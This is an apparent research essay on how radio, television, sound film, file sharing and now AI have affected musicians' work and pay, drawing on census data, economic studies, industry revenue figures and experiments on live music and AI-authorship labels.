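The number of musicians and composers rose by only about 6% in the 1980s, and Ellis and Beresford describe growth as having stopped. But large rises or falls in the amount of work per musician may not show up in a headcount. The share of musicians and composers who worked full time all year, meaning at least 35 hours a week for at least 50 weeks, rose from 16.4% in 1980 to 23.9% in 1990. Multiplying these shares by the headcounts gives an increase from about 23,000 to about 35,000 full-time musicians, although some of their hours may have been in other jobs.

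In 1990, three quarters of musicians and composers did not work full time all year, compared with about half of all professionals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still describes part-time and intermittent work as common among musicians, and notes that some hold full-time jobs in other occupations and perform on the side. The census stops counting a player as a musician if her engagements decline until her other job takes up more hours, even if she still plays every weekend.

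The census figures can also include people with no work. Of the 96,500 musicians and composers in the 1970 count, 6,500 were unemployed. That was an unemployment rate of 6.7%, compared with 1.8% for professional and technical workers as a whole.

Pay is harder to measure because the published medians cover so few musicians. In 1989, men who worked full time all year as musicians or composers had median earnings of $22,988, or 57% of the median for professional men. Women had median earnings of $18,653, or 68% of the median for professional women. After inflation, men's earnings had risen by 11% over the decade and women's by 27%. These figures leave out the three quarters of musicians who did not work full time all year, and today's official hourly median leaves out the self-employed, who hold nearly half the jobs.

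Musicians have also grown older. In 1990 the average male musician was 35 and the average female musician 41. In 2024 they were 45 and 52, according to Data USA, and there were almost as many musicians aged 65 to 69 (10,749) as aged 30 to 34 (11,206). Some of the older musicians may have retired from other careers and now play for a church, but the survey records them the same way as a 30-year-old trying to make a living playing in bars.

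## Statistical studies of radio, television and file sharing

Local figures can isolate the effect of radio better than national census totals, because families bought radios much sooner in some places than in others. If musicians did worse where a technology arrived early than in otherwise similar places where it arrived late, the technology probably caused the difference, but such similar places are hard to find.

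### Radio in 3,063 counties

In 1930 census takers asked every household whether it had a radio. In *Radio Killed the Dancehall Star*, Mauri used the answers to calculate the share of people with a radio at home in each of 3,063 US counties, then compared it with the number of musicians per head in 1930, allowing for the number in 1920.

Counties with more radios had fewer musicians, even after Mauri also allowed for differences in population density, unemployment, literacy and several other things. Radio may have put musicians out of work. But people may instead have bought radios because a dance hall had closed for some other reason and they had nowhere to go in the evening. To rule this out, Mauri needed something that made radios more common in some counties than in others but had no connection with their musical life.

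Mauri used differences in how well the ground conducts electricity. Stations of the time broadcast on AM, and an AM signal travels along the surface of the earth. It carries much farther over salt water or soil that conducts well than over dry or mountainous land. Mauri drew 100 straight lines outward from the middle of each county across a map of ground conductivity, and calculated how far away along each line a standard 10-kilowatt transmitter could stand before its signal became too weak to pick up in the county. The 100 distances mark out an area, and the more land it contains, the more places a station could be and still reach the county's listeners.

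Counties with larger areas did have more radios. Mauri used this relationship to estimate how many people in each county would have had a radio because of the soil, and compared that estimate, instead of actual ownership, with the number of musicians. Economists call this method instrumental variables. For example, two counties might have the same number of musicians in 1920 and differ only in their soil. By 1930, 40% of people in the county with better soil have a radio, compared with 30% in the other. The first has 10 musicians for every 10,000 people and the second has 11. If soil can affect the number of musicians only through radio, the ten extra percentage points of radio ownership reduced the number of musicians in the first county by one per 10,000 people.

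With this method, the estimated overall loss became a small gain, with a margin of error that included zero. Mauri suspects the simple comparison was misleading because people in places that were already losing musicians took up radio early.

Mauri let the effect of radio vary with the share of people living in towns and cities, because an average close to zero can result from gains in some counties and losses in others. Radio made little or no difference in rural counties. It increased the number of musicians where 30% to 40% of people lived in towns, and reduced it where more than 80% did. Mauri's explanation is that city people already had plenty of live music and used radio as a cheaper alternative, while radio gave people in less urban counties a taste for professional music, which they had rarely been able to hear.

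Mauri seems to report these effects in the wrong unit. Mauri gives musicians as 0.94% of the population in 1920 and 1.1% in 1930. That would mean about a million musicians in 1920, when the census counted 130,000 musicians and music teachers. The 1920 share is also nearly twenty times the average of 49 per 100,000 people that Koenig gives for musicians, actors, dancers, athletes and other entertainers combined. If the figure is instead 0.94 per thousand people, there were about 100,000 musicians in 1920, which is believable.

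On that reading, a ten-percentage-point increase in radio ownership meant about 50 fewer musicians per million people in a county that was 90% urban, a drop equal to 4% to 5% of the national average. In a county that was half urban, the same increase meant 20 to 30 more musicians per million. The mistake in the unit doesn't affect the direction of either result.

The 100,000 figure also suggests that many of Mauri's musicians were teachers. Mauri tried to exclude teachers by dropping people in educational services, but this removed only about 30,000 of the 130,000, even though teachers probably made up about half of the people under that census heading. A piano teacher who gave lessons at home may well have remained in the sample. Koenig, who used the same industry code, warns that its coverage changes considerably from one census to the next. Some of the gain in moderately urban counties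 could therefore have come from new pupils rather than new audiences for live music.

The difference between urban and rural counties is also less certain than the headline result suggests. Mauri used a flexible curve to describe how radio's effect changes with a county's urban share. None of the curve's four radio terms is clearly different from zero by itself, though they can still be informative together. Mauri found no relationship in a simpler model, where the effect could only rise or fall steadily with the urban share.

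Sound film is another possible explanation for the losses in cities. The AFM counted nearly 6,000 fewer theatre musicians in 1929–30 than in the year before, and most of them must have lived in cities. The soil had nothing to do with which cinemas installed sound, so in a large group of counties the cinema losses would average out. Few counties were more than 80% urban, though. If the cities with the best reception happened to lose more cinema players than the rest, Mauri's estimate would include some of those losses. (Washington's cinema musicians don't affect it, because they lost their jobs six months after the census.)

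Terrain can also affect musicians in ways unrelated to radio. Mountain counties have poor reception, but touring bands might also avoid them because they are hard to travel in. Mauri compared counties within the same region and controlled for average income in each state, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

Mauri counted people, not pay or hours, so the figures do not show whether a dance-band player lost half his engagements to radio or how much a singer was paid for a national program.

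### Television and the license freeze

Koenig's study of television has a better comparison group because the federal government decided where stations could open, then stopped issuing licenses partway through the rollout. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, ranked places by fixed characteristics such as population, so unusually successful nightclubs could not move a town up the list. In 1948 the FCC found a mistake in its model of how far signals traveled, which had let neighboring stations interfere with each other. It stopped granting licenses for four years while it reviewed the model. The towns next in line were still waiting during the 1950 census, for reasons unrelated to their entertainers.

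Early stations also had to make most of their own programs. Recorded shows looked poor, few links existed for sending programs between cities, and FCC rules required a station's main studio to be in the community it served. So each new station gave local performers a far larger audience. Koenig estimates that live shows had reached 1,165 people on average, while the typical station could reach about 75,000 households. The videotape recorder arrived in 1956, and filming then moved to Los Angeles and New York. If the stations had been changing local entertainers' pay, the effect should have faded afterward.

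Koenig used the censuses of 1940 to 1970 to compare 722 local labor markets, each a city or town and the area from which people commute to it. He subtracted the change in places that didn't get a station from the change over the same years in places that did. This cancels out anything that affected the whole country equally, such as the war.

The table shows the effect of a local station on the number of entertainers at each level of pay. The levels are based on the pay of all American earners, so an entertainer in the top row earned more than 99% of them.

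| Position among all US earners | Effect of a local station on the number of entertainers |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | About doubled |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Up by about half, though the estimate can't rule out no change |
| 90th to 95th percentile | Little or no gain |
| 75th to 90th percentile | Down by about half |
| 50th to 75th percentile | Down by a similar amount |
| 25th to 50th percentile | Little change or a small fall |
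| Bottom quarter | Small rise |

The top 1% of entertainers also increased their share of all entertainers' wages by just over half. The gains went largely to people who were already successful. Koenig found 59 stars from a 1949 list of television stars in the 1940 census, and about 60% of them had been among the best-paid tenth of Americans before they appeared on television.

One local star was Korla Pandit, an organist who pretended to be Indian and played in a jeweled turban on a Los Angeles station several days a week. A poll in a local television magazine named him the local performer who most deserved a national audience. He never got one, and by the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at shopping mall openings.

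Several checks support the idea that television caused these changes. The number of very highly paid entertainers didn't rise in places where the freeze had blocked a station. Doctors, engineers and managers in the cities with stations didn't see a similar jump in top pay, so a general local boom can't explain the entertainers' gains. By 1970, when local filming had ended, the difference between cities with early stations and other places had disappeared.

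Stars gained much less where they had only one station to work for. The share of entertainers in the top 1% barely rose in cities with one station, and rose about nine percentage points more in cities with two or more, with a wide margin of error.

The losses spread over a wider area than the gains. The number of entertainers fell by about 13% in places that could receive a television signal, compared with places that couldn't, though the margin of error is wide, from about 1% to more than 20%. In 1949 only about 5% of local labor markets had a station that filmed shows, but signals often reached well beyond them. Towns that only received another city's station had no new stars of their own, and their performers had to compete with that city's stars.

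Koenig also studied attendance and spending at more than 4,000 county fairs between 1946 and 1957, and found some evidence that viewers were giving up live shows. Overall, television reduced both attendance and spending by about 5%, but that estimate is uncertain. Spending fell most clearly on grandstand shows, the part of the fair most like a television program, while spending on candy and rides held up. Early television was mostly live, so people who gave up grandstand shows for television were still choosing to watch human performers, but not in person.

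The February 2021 draft of the study overstates how much larger audiences raised top pay. Koenig estimated that the elasticity of top pay with respect to audience size was 0.17, meaning that a 1% larger audience raised top pay by 0.17%. Audiences for the biggest shows had grown about 200-fold by 2010. Koenig multiplied 200 by 0.17 and concluded that larger audiences should have raised top pay 34-fold, two-thirds of the actual 50-fold rise. But an elasticity works as an exponent, so the predicted rise is 200 to the power of 0.17, or about 2.5-fold, which leaves most of the growth in top pay to other causes. The conclusion of the December 2021 version omits the claim.

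The study's main results group musicians with actors, dancers, athletes and other entertainers. They also cover only wages, because the census didn't ask about business income in a consistent way. They therefore leave out income such as a bandleader's share of ticket sales or the fees a pianist billed to each hotel separately.

The results probably apply best to acts that people went out specifically to see, since Rosen's theory assumes that listeners care a good deal about who is performing. A hotel that wanted quiet dinner music may not have needed an outstanding pianist, and its pianist was more likely to lose work to a cheap machine than to a famous rival.

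### File sharing and the concert stage

Radio and television made performances available to people who weren't in the room. File sharing, which spread after Napster launched in 1999, let people copy recordings for free. Unlike sound film, it threatened musicians' income from recordings rather than from live performance, since fans who downloaded an album still had to buy a ticket to see the band.

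Mortimer, Nosko and Sorensen (2012), in *Supply responses to digital distribution*, found that as file sharing spread, album sales fell but demand for concerts by lesser-known artists rose. They suggest that people discovered these artists through free copies and then paid to see them. File sharing made little difference to concert income for the biggest names, presumably because most potential ticket buyers had already heard of them.

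File sharing hurt record companies and artists who earned more from albums than from touring, and it helped touring artists without a large following. This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that recordings can complement live music. The gains went to less popular performers than in Koenig's study of television, probably because a television station gave one performer the audience that several others used to share, whereas file sharing made it cheaper for listeners to try bands whose albums they would not have bought.

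A cinema pianist in 1929 could not have gained in the same way. The recordings that replaced her were of someone else's playing, so a film with an excellent score did not make people want to hear her. Even the "small" artists in the file-sharing study had albums that strangers could find online, which most wedding bands and hotel pianists don't have.

### Film actors and telephone operators

Sound film also disrupted the careers of actors, who, unlike cinema musicians, were still needed to make films. Hanssen (2020), in *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, followed nearly 10,000 film actors from 1920 to 1940 and found that careers ended more often during the transition to sound, for both minor actors and stars.

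Film careers also remained riskier after the transition to sound than they had been in the silent era. Hanssen calculated the chance that a working actor would get no more film roles. This chance was 30% to 50% lower in the silent era than during the transition, but only 10% lower once sound was established. An actor in the 1930s was therefore roughly 30% to 80% more likely to drop out than an actor in the silent era. Yet the number of actors cast in feature films rose substantially, partly because sound made films more popular. Someone who looked only at the number of film actors might have concluded that sound was good for the occupation, although many of the people who had been in it lost their careers. Counts of musicians can mislead in the same way, because newcomers replace players who have left.

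Telephone operators lost their work more completely. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, then the largest employer in the United States, converted over half of the country's telephone network so that callers could dial numbers themselves. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that switched at different times. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80% and never recovered.

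Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as young women before it. More of them became typists, secretaries or restaurant workers, for similar or slightly lower pay. Feigenbaum and Gross also traced the women who were already operators from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website because many had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, these women were less likely to be working than similar women in cities that had kept manual exchanges, and those who did work were more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found something similar among dismissed cinema musicians in Washington.

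The next generation of musicians may not have done as well as the next generation of operators. Operators were mostly young and often left after a few years, and the offices that hired typists wanted women much like them. Feigenbaum and Gross also found that the job losses seemed to outweigh the new openings in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Depression had weakened demand. Cinema owners dismissed most of their musicians just as the Depression began.

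The operators' case also shows that employment can recover even when customers have no lasting preference for human work. Other employers hired the next generation of young women for different jobs, so their employment didn't depend on customers paying extra for a human operator. By this measure, a young woman who might have become a cinema organist but became a secretary instead would count as a success, although a census would show one fewer musician.

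### Where the studies agree, and what none of them measured

Each technology affected performers unevenly, so a single average for the occupation would have left out most of what happened. Live performers lost most in the large cities in Mauri's study, where there were already plenty of them, and in the areas with a television signal in Koenig's, where people could easily watch someone else. Neither result is certain, but the venue model also predicts them, since a machine has little to replace in a place with little live music.

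The evidence for gains at the top comes mainly from Koenig. Mauri had no figures for pay and could only suggest that radio widened the gap between famous musicians and the rest. The file-sharing study found that concert gains were largest for artists below the top, although the artists who benefited were already far more successful than a local dance band.

None of the studies measured hours of live playing. Mauri and Koenig relied on census occupations, which have the gaps already described. No one followed individual musicians through the arrival of radio as Feigenbaum and Gross followed operators, so it is unknown whether the musicians who disappeared from Mauri's city counties retired, changed occupation or moved to a smaller town where there was more work.

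No one measured how much listeners valued live music, either. As in the invented town, the 13% fall in Koenig's study could have happened even if audiences much preferred live shows, but not enough to pay for a ticket and an evening out. The rise in concert demand after file sharing could instead overstate the value of live performance. Fans paid more to see artists they had discovered online, but the study can't separate what they paid to be in the same room from what they paid to see that particular artist.

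## Who buys live music today and who earns from it

The concert business has grown into a large worldwide industry since file sharing cut record sales. A few very large shows bring in much of the money, and many musicians earn their living from work that doesn't involve ticket sales. This limits what the totals that promoters and trade bodies publish several times a year can show about whether audiences will always want human performers.

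### Live and recorded revenue

The largest promoter, Live Nation (2026), reports that 159 million people attended its 55,000 shows in 2025 and that its concerts took in $20.9 billion, or about $131 a person. Growth then sped up, and in the third quarter of 2026 the whole company took in $10.1 billion, 19% more than a year earlier (Lind, 2026). Its chief executive, Michael Rapino, said people come because nobody can replicate being there in a world of "AI-generated everything". But he has a commercial interest in that explanation, and 60% of the extra fans that quarter were outside the United States, so the growth seems to come more from Live Nation opening new markets than from people turning away from machines.

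Estimates of worldwide live music revenue differ by several billion dollars. The market research firm Omdia puts 2025 ticket sales at more than $40 billion, up 2.5% from 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global live music revenue tops $40bn with further growth expected* (2026). Goldman Sachs had forecast $38.2 billion for the year, a 10% increase, according to Access All Areas' *Live music industry’s value to nearly double by 2035* (2025). The accounting firm PwC expects live music revenue to grow by 2.1% a year and pass $41.5 billion in 2030, which implies about $37 billion in 2025.

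Recorded music brought in just over $30 billion worldwide in 2025, according to IFPI, the record industry's international trade body. This figure is not directly comparable with the estimates for live music, which look larger but count what fans spend. Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI’s Global Music Report 2026* stresses that IFPI counts only wholesale revenue, the money that reaches labels, distributors and artists. That leaves out the share of subscription fees that streaming services keep. PwC expects streaming to bring in $56.6 billion in 2030, well ahead of live music.

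The gap looks even wider in Britain. The trade body LIVE estimates that consumers spent £7.6 billion on live music in 2025, up 12.9%, according to Access All Areas' *UK live music sector reaches record £7.6bn spend*. That is nearly five times the £1.57 billion that BPI, the record companies' association, reports for recorded music. After inflation, the record business is still well below its 2006 level, according to Complete Music Update's *New generation of British artists propel UK record industry to £1.5 billion*. However, BPI's figure is wholesale, while LIVE's is consumer spending. LIVE's total also probably includes much besides tickets, since it is about $10 billion, a quarter of Omdia's figure for ticket sales worldwide.

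In the United States, wholesale revenue from recordings reached $11.5 billion in 2025, according to RIAA's *2025 Year-End Music Industry Revenue Report* (2026). North American ticket sales for the top 100 touring acts were $5.8 billion, down 6.6% in a year but 55% above 2019, according to the trade magazine Pollstar (2025). That figure excludes all other acts, so it is only a minimum for live music sales and a poor estimate of the total.

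### The live work that survived and the work that recordings took

Concerts are only one of the ways musicians still get paid to play in person. The table sorts the main ones by who hires the musicians and who ultimately pays.

| Work | Who hires the players | Who pays in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stadium, arena and club concerts | Promoters and venues | Listeners, through tickets and drinks |
| Worship | Congregations | Members, through donations |
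| Weddings and parties | The hosts | The hosts, while the guests listen free |
| Bars and hotels | The owner | Customers, through the bill |
| Orchestras | Nonprofit or public organizations | Listeners and donors, and in much of Europe the state |
| Theatre pits | Producers | Listeners, through tickets |
| Military bands | The armed forces | Taxpayers |

Listeners choose and pay for the music at concerts and musicals, though orchestra audiences pay only part of the cost. Elsewhere, someone else pays and may have other reasons for hiring musicians. The US armed forces, for example, had roughly 6,500 band musicians in the mid-2010s, more than the concert scenes in many countries could support, and their jobs depended on ceremony and the defense budget.

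Worship matters most for employment, since more than two fifths of American musicians and singers work for religious organizations. Congregations fund the music through donations, which also pay for the building and the minister, rather than through tickets. They could sing along to a recording, but it couldn't slow down for an elderly congregation or add a verse when the collection takes too long.

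Recordings have replaced live musicians in most work where music accompanies something else. Hardly any cinemas employ musicians, and most restaurants and shops that want background music play recordings. Radio stations no longer keep staff bands. Theatre pits are an exception, partly because a conductor can follow singers and dancers as their timing changes from night to night, and partly because the musicians' union still has minimum orchestra sizes on Broadway.

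Dancing is an exception in the other direction. People went out for the music, but recordings still displaced live bands. A DJ is also paid to perform, but one DJ replaces four or five players, so dances now provide far fewer hours of work. Wedding hosts face the same choice between a band and a DJ. The most successful DJs sell tickets under their own names. Allen and Gensler (2026), in *Mid-Year Business Analysis*, list the DJ Illenium beside the Eagles among the acts with residencies at Sphere, a Las Vegas arena with an enormous screen. Concert totals therefore include shows where most of the sound is recorded.

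### How acts share concert income

In his 2019 book Rockonomics, the economist Alan Krueger calculated that the top 1% of touring acts took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 60% in 2017. Rosen's theory predicts something like this when one performer can reach a larger audience. Loudspeakers and video screens let one act fill a stadium, and recordings give that act fans in many cities, although a concert can't be copied the way a broadcast can.

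Newer figures rank a fixed number of acts, whereas Krueger's measure used a percentage of them. Pollstar's top 100 tours took in $8.9 billion worldwide in 2025, about 22% of Omdia's estimate for all ticket sales. Beyoncé, Oasis and Coldplay together sold about $1.2 billion of tickets, or 3% of the world total.

The distance between the largest and smallest rooms has grown as well. The average stadium concert in Pollstar's data took in $7.11 million in 2025, up 19% in a year. In venues with 750 seats or fewer the average was $10,627, down 18.6% over three years. One stadium show now takes in as much as about 670 shows in small rooms. (Pollstar relies on what venues report, and the mix of small venues that report may change from year to year.)

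Allen and Gensler counted 11 stadium tours in the first half of Pollstar's 2026 year, down from 18 a year earlier. The average take per show for the top 100 acts fell by 5%, but their total sales rose by 12.3% to a record $3.16 billion because they played more shows. Their North American sales were flat. Smaller acts don't seem to have gained the business that stadiums lost. Allen and Gensler also report that many mid-sized and smaller venues are struggling to cover their costs, and that some artists have given up touring because they can't make a profit from it.

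Unmet demand for a star doesn't easily turn into demand for other musicians. In *The Glorious Future of Live Music*, published in The Honest Broker, the critic Ted Gioia argues that nothing can replace live music. He reports that 14 million users tried to buy 625,000 tickets for the second leg of Taylor Swift's Eras tour, or about 22 users for every ticket. Most of those who missed out presumably wanted to see Swift herself, and a good local singer would have been a poor substitute. A working musician who commented on the essay agreed with Gioia but had seen many local venues close.

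Performers also receive only part of gross sales. The nearly $15 billion that Live Nation spent on artists and shows in 2025 covered stages and production as well as performers. Stars pay for the backing band, the crew and the trucks out of their share of the gross. Krueger's 60% measures the revenue that top acts generate, while a guitarist in the backing band may earn an ordinary professional wage.

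### Small venues

The British charity Music Venue Trust (2026) surveys what it calls grassroots music venues. There were 801 of them in 2025, and more than four fifths held 500 people or fewer. The average room held 316 people, and the average ticketed show drew 122 at £11.56 each.

Live music cost these venues £255.9 million and brought in £179.2 million, or 70p for every pound spent. Sales of drinks, food and T-shirts cover the loss, as the Trust's chief executive explained in Access All Areas. Still, 53.8% of the venues made no profit in the year. The Trust gives the average profit margin as 2.5%, though its totals for income and spending imply a little over 4%.

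Losing money on the music can still make sense for owners, since people who come for the band also buy drinks. The shortfall is about £620 per music event, or roughly £5 a head, which two or three drinks might cover. Still, most venues made no profit even with the drinks.

Some of the money for smaller shows comes from people who don't attend them. The industry has set up a fund, the LIVE Trust, that takes £1 from each ticket at larger shows and passes it to smaller ones. More than 100 artists had joined by the time LIVE published its report on 2025. Nonprofit organizations run 38% of the venues, and the average venue has about four volunteers.

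The Trust also counts about 1.06 million individual performances a year, with a five-piece band playing one night counted as five. If the venues had handed over all their live music income to performers, and paid nothing to sound engineers or door staff, each performer would have received an average of about £169 a night. The real average must have been much lower unless bar takings made up the difference.

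### What musicians earn

The median wage for musicians and singers was just over $42 an hour in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose figure excludes the self-employed. Full-time work at that rate would bring in about $88,000 a year, but hardly any musicians or singers have full-time work at that rate all year.

Surveys that cover the whole year find much lower incomes. In 2018 the Music Industry Research Association and Princeton University surveyed 1,227 American musicians, and the median respondent earned between $20,000 and $25,000 a year. Sixty-one percent said their income from music didn't cover their living expenses. In Britain, the Musicians' Union and the charity Help Musicians surveyed nearly 6,000 musicians in 2023. Respondents earned an average of £20,700 a year from music, and 43% earned less than £14,000. Musicians chose whether to answer each survey,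 so the results may not be typical of the trade.

These figures are consistent if musicians are fairly well paid by the hour but play few hours. A player who gets $200 for a three-hour engagement earns a good rate, but may have only one engagement that week, plus unpaid practice and travel. In the British survey, 53% of musicians had income from outside music. The AFM's members were in much the same position in 1913, so streaming did not create the part-time musician.

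Musicians also combine several kinds of musical work. DiCola's *Money from Music* describes an internet survey of more than 5,000 American musicians in the fall of 2011, when downloads were still a major business. Eighty-two percent earned money from more than one role, such as performing, teaching, composing or session work. DiCola sorted their revenue by its connection to copyright. Compositions and recordings directly provided 12%, and another 10% had a mixed connection. The other 78% came from sources such as performance fees and salaries, which have at most an indirect connection.

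Most of these musicians therefore earned little from work that can be copied for everybody. The best-paid composers, however, got 68% of their revenue directly from copyright. DiCola's sample includes teachers and composers as well as performers, so the 78% doesn't measure live playing alone. But it helps explain why file sharing hurt record companies more than the average working player.

### ABBA Voyage and the event without the star

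ABBA Voyage opened in London in May 2022, in an arena for about 3,000 people that the producers built for the show. Digital versions of the Swedish pop group's four members, looking as they did in the 1970s, sing and dance on a huge screen while a ten-piece band plays live beside it. The members themselves, who were in their seventies when the show opened, don't appear. The show was still running three years after it opened.

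Some audiences pay concert prices for a show where the star isn't present, so part of what people buy at a concert must be the event itself, including the crowd, the volume and the familiar songs. This makes it harder to treat ordinary ticket sales as payment for the performer's presence. A fan at a Coldplay concert may want to be in the same stadium as Chris Martin, or may mostly want to sing along with 80,000 other people, and the ticket price covers both.

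The live band complicates this, because the vocals come from recordings and the producers could have saved ten salaries by using recorded instruments too. They evidently thought the players were worth the money, perhaps because the audience would otherwise have felt it was watching a film. But nobody has sold the same show without the band, so any estimate of the band's contribution is a guess. Fans also could not have bought tickets to see the real ABBA, which stopped touring around 1980. The show depends heavily on ABBA's fame, and ten musicians beside a screen of invented singers might not fill the arena for a month.

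Sphere has gone further by showing a version of the 1939 film The Wizard of Oz, with no live performers. The company that owns the arena took in $274.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Lind (2026), in *The Biz*, links its run of strong results to the film's success. That revenue includes concerts, so the film earned only part of it. Even so, people will pay to go out to a spectacle even if nobody is there but the audience and the staff.

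ABBA Voyage employs musicians, but few for the size of its audience. It has one player for every 300 people in a full house, compared with about one performer for every 14 at a typical show in a British grassroots venue.

### Ticket money and hours of playing

Rising ticket sales show that people still want to go out and hear music even though recordings are cheap. The totals leave out how much of the money went to musicians and how many of them shared it, so it is unclear from them how many hours of playing the money paid for.

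In Britain, spending on live music rose by 12.9% in 2025, but the number of jobs in the sector fell by 0.1%, to 234,456, by LIVE's estimate. The House of Lords Library gives almost the same total for 2024. The total includes bar staff, security guards and technicians as well as performers, and nearly four fifths of the jobs are casual. A casual job may last for one festival weekend or a whole season, so even a rise in the number of jobs would have been weak evidence of more work.

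LIVE credits much of the growth to stadium and arena tours. Wembley Stadium held 26 concerts that summer, and more than two million people went. Britain's small venues would need about 16,400 ticketed shows of average size, with roughly 141,000 individual performances, to draw the same number. Wembley's total would have been 1,300 performances if every concert had put 50 musicians on stage. Most of those fans would not otherwise have spent the evening in a small club, so Wembley didn't destroy that much work. But the comparison shows that spending on live music can grow a lot without creating much work for musicians.

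The Music Venue Trust's figures suggest that musicians had less work in small venues in the same year. The venues held about 12,500 more events than in 2024, but comedy, theatre and other non-musical events nearly doubled, adding about 21,000, so music events probably fell by 8,000 or more. The fall was in free events, since ticketed music events rose by about 4,500. The average number of performers per event also fell, from 9 to 8.6. Together these changes imply that individual performances fell by about a tenth, while the average venue's audience grew by 13%. This is one year's survey, and some of the lost nights may have paid badly, but it is closer to a measure of musicians' hours than any of the revenue totals.

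Attendance can also fall for one kind of music while the industry's revenue climbs. In an essay on the economics of jazz, the blogger ted241 cites federal arts surveys in which about 22 million American adults went to a live jazz performance in 2002 and about 16 million in 2022. The adult population grew by about a quarter in that time, so the share of adults who went fell by roughly two fifths. The 2022 survey came soon after the pandemic, which accounts for some of the drop, but attendance had already fallen to 17.6 million by 2008. The blogger considers the attendance figures good news because revenue from recorded jazz fell by about 80% in less than a decade.

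## Experiments on what people pay for live and human-made work

A concert ticket pays for several things, such as the musician's presence and the star's name. Experiments can separate them by keeping the music the same and changing one thing at a time. Researchers have used this method to compare live performances with recordings, and to test whether people value something more when they know a person made it. The live-music experiments measured brain activity, movement or ratings. Several of the experiments on human and machine work also had participants spend real money.

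### Live and recorded versions of the same music

In October 2015 the Canadian rock singer Ian Fletcher Thornley launched an album in a small concert hall at McMaster University that doubles as a laboratory. For *How Live Music Moves Us*, Swarbrick, Bosnyak and colleagues (2019) recruited some of his fans and some people with no particular interest in him, and randomly assigned them to one of two events. One group came in the afternoon and heard the album over loudspeakers, with the band's instruments standing unplayed on the stage. The other came in the evening and saw Thornley and his band play the new songs over the same loudspeakers. Cameras tracked markers on the listeners' caps.

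Among the 49 people whose data the researchers used, heads moved at an average of 15.6 millimeters a second at the live concert and 7.6 at the playback. People at the live concert did not keep time with the beat any better, except in the last song, an old hit. Fans moved nearly twice as fast as the others (15.2 against 8.0), so being a fan of Thornley made about as much difference as hearing him live. Non-fans also moved more when the music was live.

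There was only one concert of each kind, though, and people in an audience copy each other, so some of the difference may be due to what happened on those particular evenings. The live audience also had a band to watch, and Thornley talked to them between songs. Still, the organizers had the band play one live song at the end of the playback to avoid disappointing his fans.

*From lab to concert hall* (Asthagiri and Loui, 2026) compared live and recorded music with the crowd and most of the spectacle removed. Each of the 21 listeners sat in a Boston concert hall with eyes closed and heard four movements of Bach. The violinist Joshua Brown played two of them live. Loudspeakers played recordings of the other two, which he had made in the same hall, at the same volume as his live playing. Listeners rated the live pieces higher for pleasure and engagement. In the fast movements, the rhythm of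 their brain activity also followed the rhythm of the notes more closely when the music was live, by 31% on the researchers' measure.

These listeners knew which performances were live, since they saw either Brown or the loudspeakers before they closed their eyes. All of them had musical training, and 12 of the 21 were at least somewhat acquainted with Brown. The loudspeakers also had a different tone from the violin, so the experiment can't show whether people were responding to Brown's presence or to a better sound.

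In a third experiment, reported in *Live music stimulates the affective brain and emotionally entrains listeners*, Trost, Trevor and colleagues (2024) scanned the brains of 27 listeners while a pianist played for them. The scanner measured activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, and the pianist watched the measurements and adjusted the playing to strengthen the response. The listeners also heard a recording of the same music by the same pianist. Live playing produced higher and steadier activity in the amygdala, according to the University of Zurich's *Live Music Emotionally Moves Us More than Streamed Music*.

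Kowatek's *We finally know why live music makes us so emotional* reports that the listeners did not know which pieces were live, so a taste for human company can't explain the result. The experiment supports the idea that music has a stronger effect when it adjusts to the listener. Good live musicians do this, but software with access to the same measurements might learn to do it too. Live playing also strengthened the response to unpleasant pieces, so a stronger response doesn't have to mean more enjoyment.

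Nobody was asked to pay in any of these experiments, and Asthagiri and Loui paid their listeners $25 each to come. Swarbrick and colleagues cite a survey in which most concertgoers said that cost did not influence their decision to attend, but that survey leaves out people who stayed home because of the price. Even if listeners would pay more for a live pianist, the extra money might not cover the pianist's fee, as in most of the invented town's restaurants.

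### Ratings of the same work under different labels

Researchers can test whether people will pay more for human-made music by giving all listeners the same piece and varying only what they are told about who made it.

An AI label often lowers ratings, but the size of the effect depends on what the researchers compare it with. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), the average liking score was 3.15 among listeners told the music was a soundtrack, 2.87 among those told it was AI-generated, and 2.89 among those told nothing. The soundtrack label therefore raised ratings, while the AI label made almost no difference. The soundtrack label suggests both that a human composed the music and that the composer was good enough to be hired for a film, so it is hard to know which of the two listeners were rewarding. The groups did not differ in how emotionally intense they found the music.

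*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which crediting an AI reduced liking for classical pieces that sounded human but did not consistently reduce liking for electronic music. Perhaps people already expect electronic music to involve machines.

An AI label can also change how people listen. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, people imagined fewer and less engaging stories in response to the same music when they believed an AI had composed it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that readers also rate creative writing lower if they think an AI wrote it or helped write it, and that several attempts to remove this effect failed.

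These findings are fairly consistent, but raters give up nothing by scoring a song low. Someone can give a song a low score because they disapprove of AI and still keep it on their playlist.

### Ratings and payments for the same story

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, collected both ratings and payments. They gave 654 Americans the first half of a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. The language model GPT-4 had written it in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the readers believed that Brown had written the story, and the researchers told the other half that ChatGPT had. Readers then stated how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text to read it.

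A computer then picked a price at random. Readers whose limit was at least that price paid that amount and got the ending, and the others kept their money. This gave readers a reason to state their limit honestly, because it determined whether they bought the ending but not what they paid. Overstating it could make them pay more than the ending was worth to them, and understating it could make them miss a bargain.

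Readers rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower when they thought ChatGPT had written it, a modest but clear difference. But they offered only 0.2 cents less to read the ending, on an average offer of about 18 cents, and almost exactly as many minutes of work. More than a third of readers said they would pay more for human writing. Those readers lowered their ratings the most when they thought the story was AI-written, but they offered about as much money for it either way.

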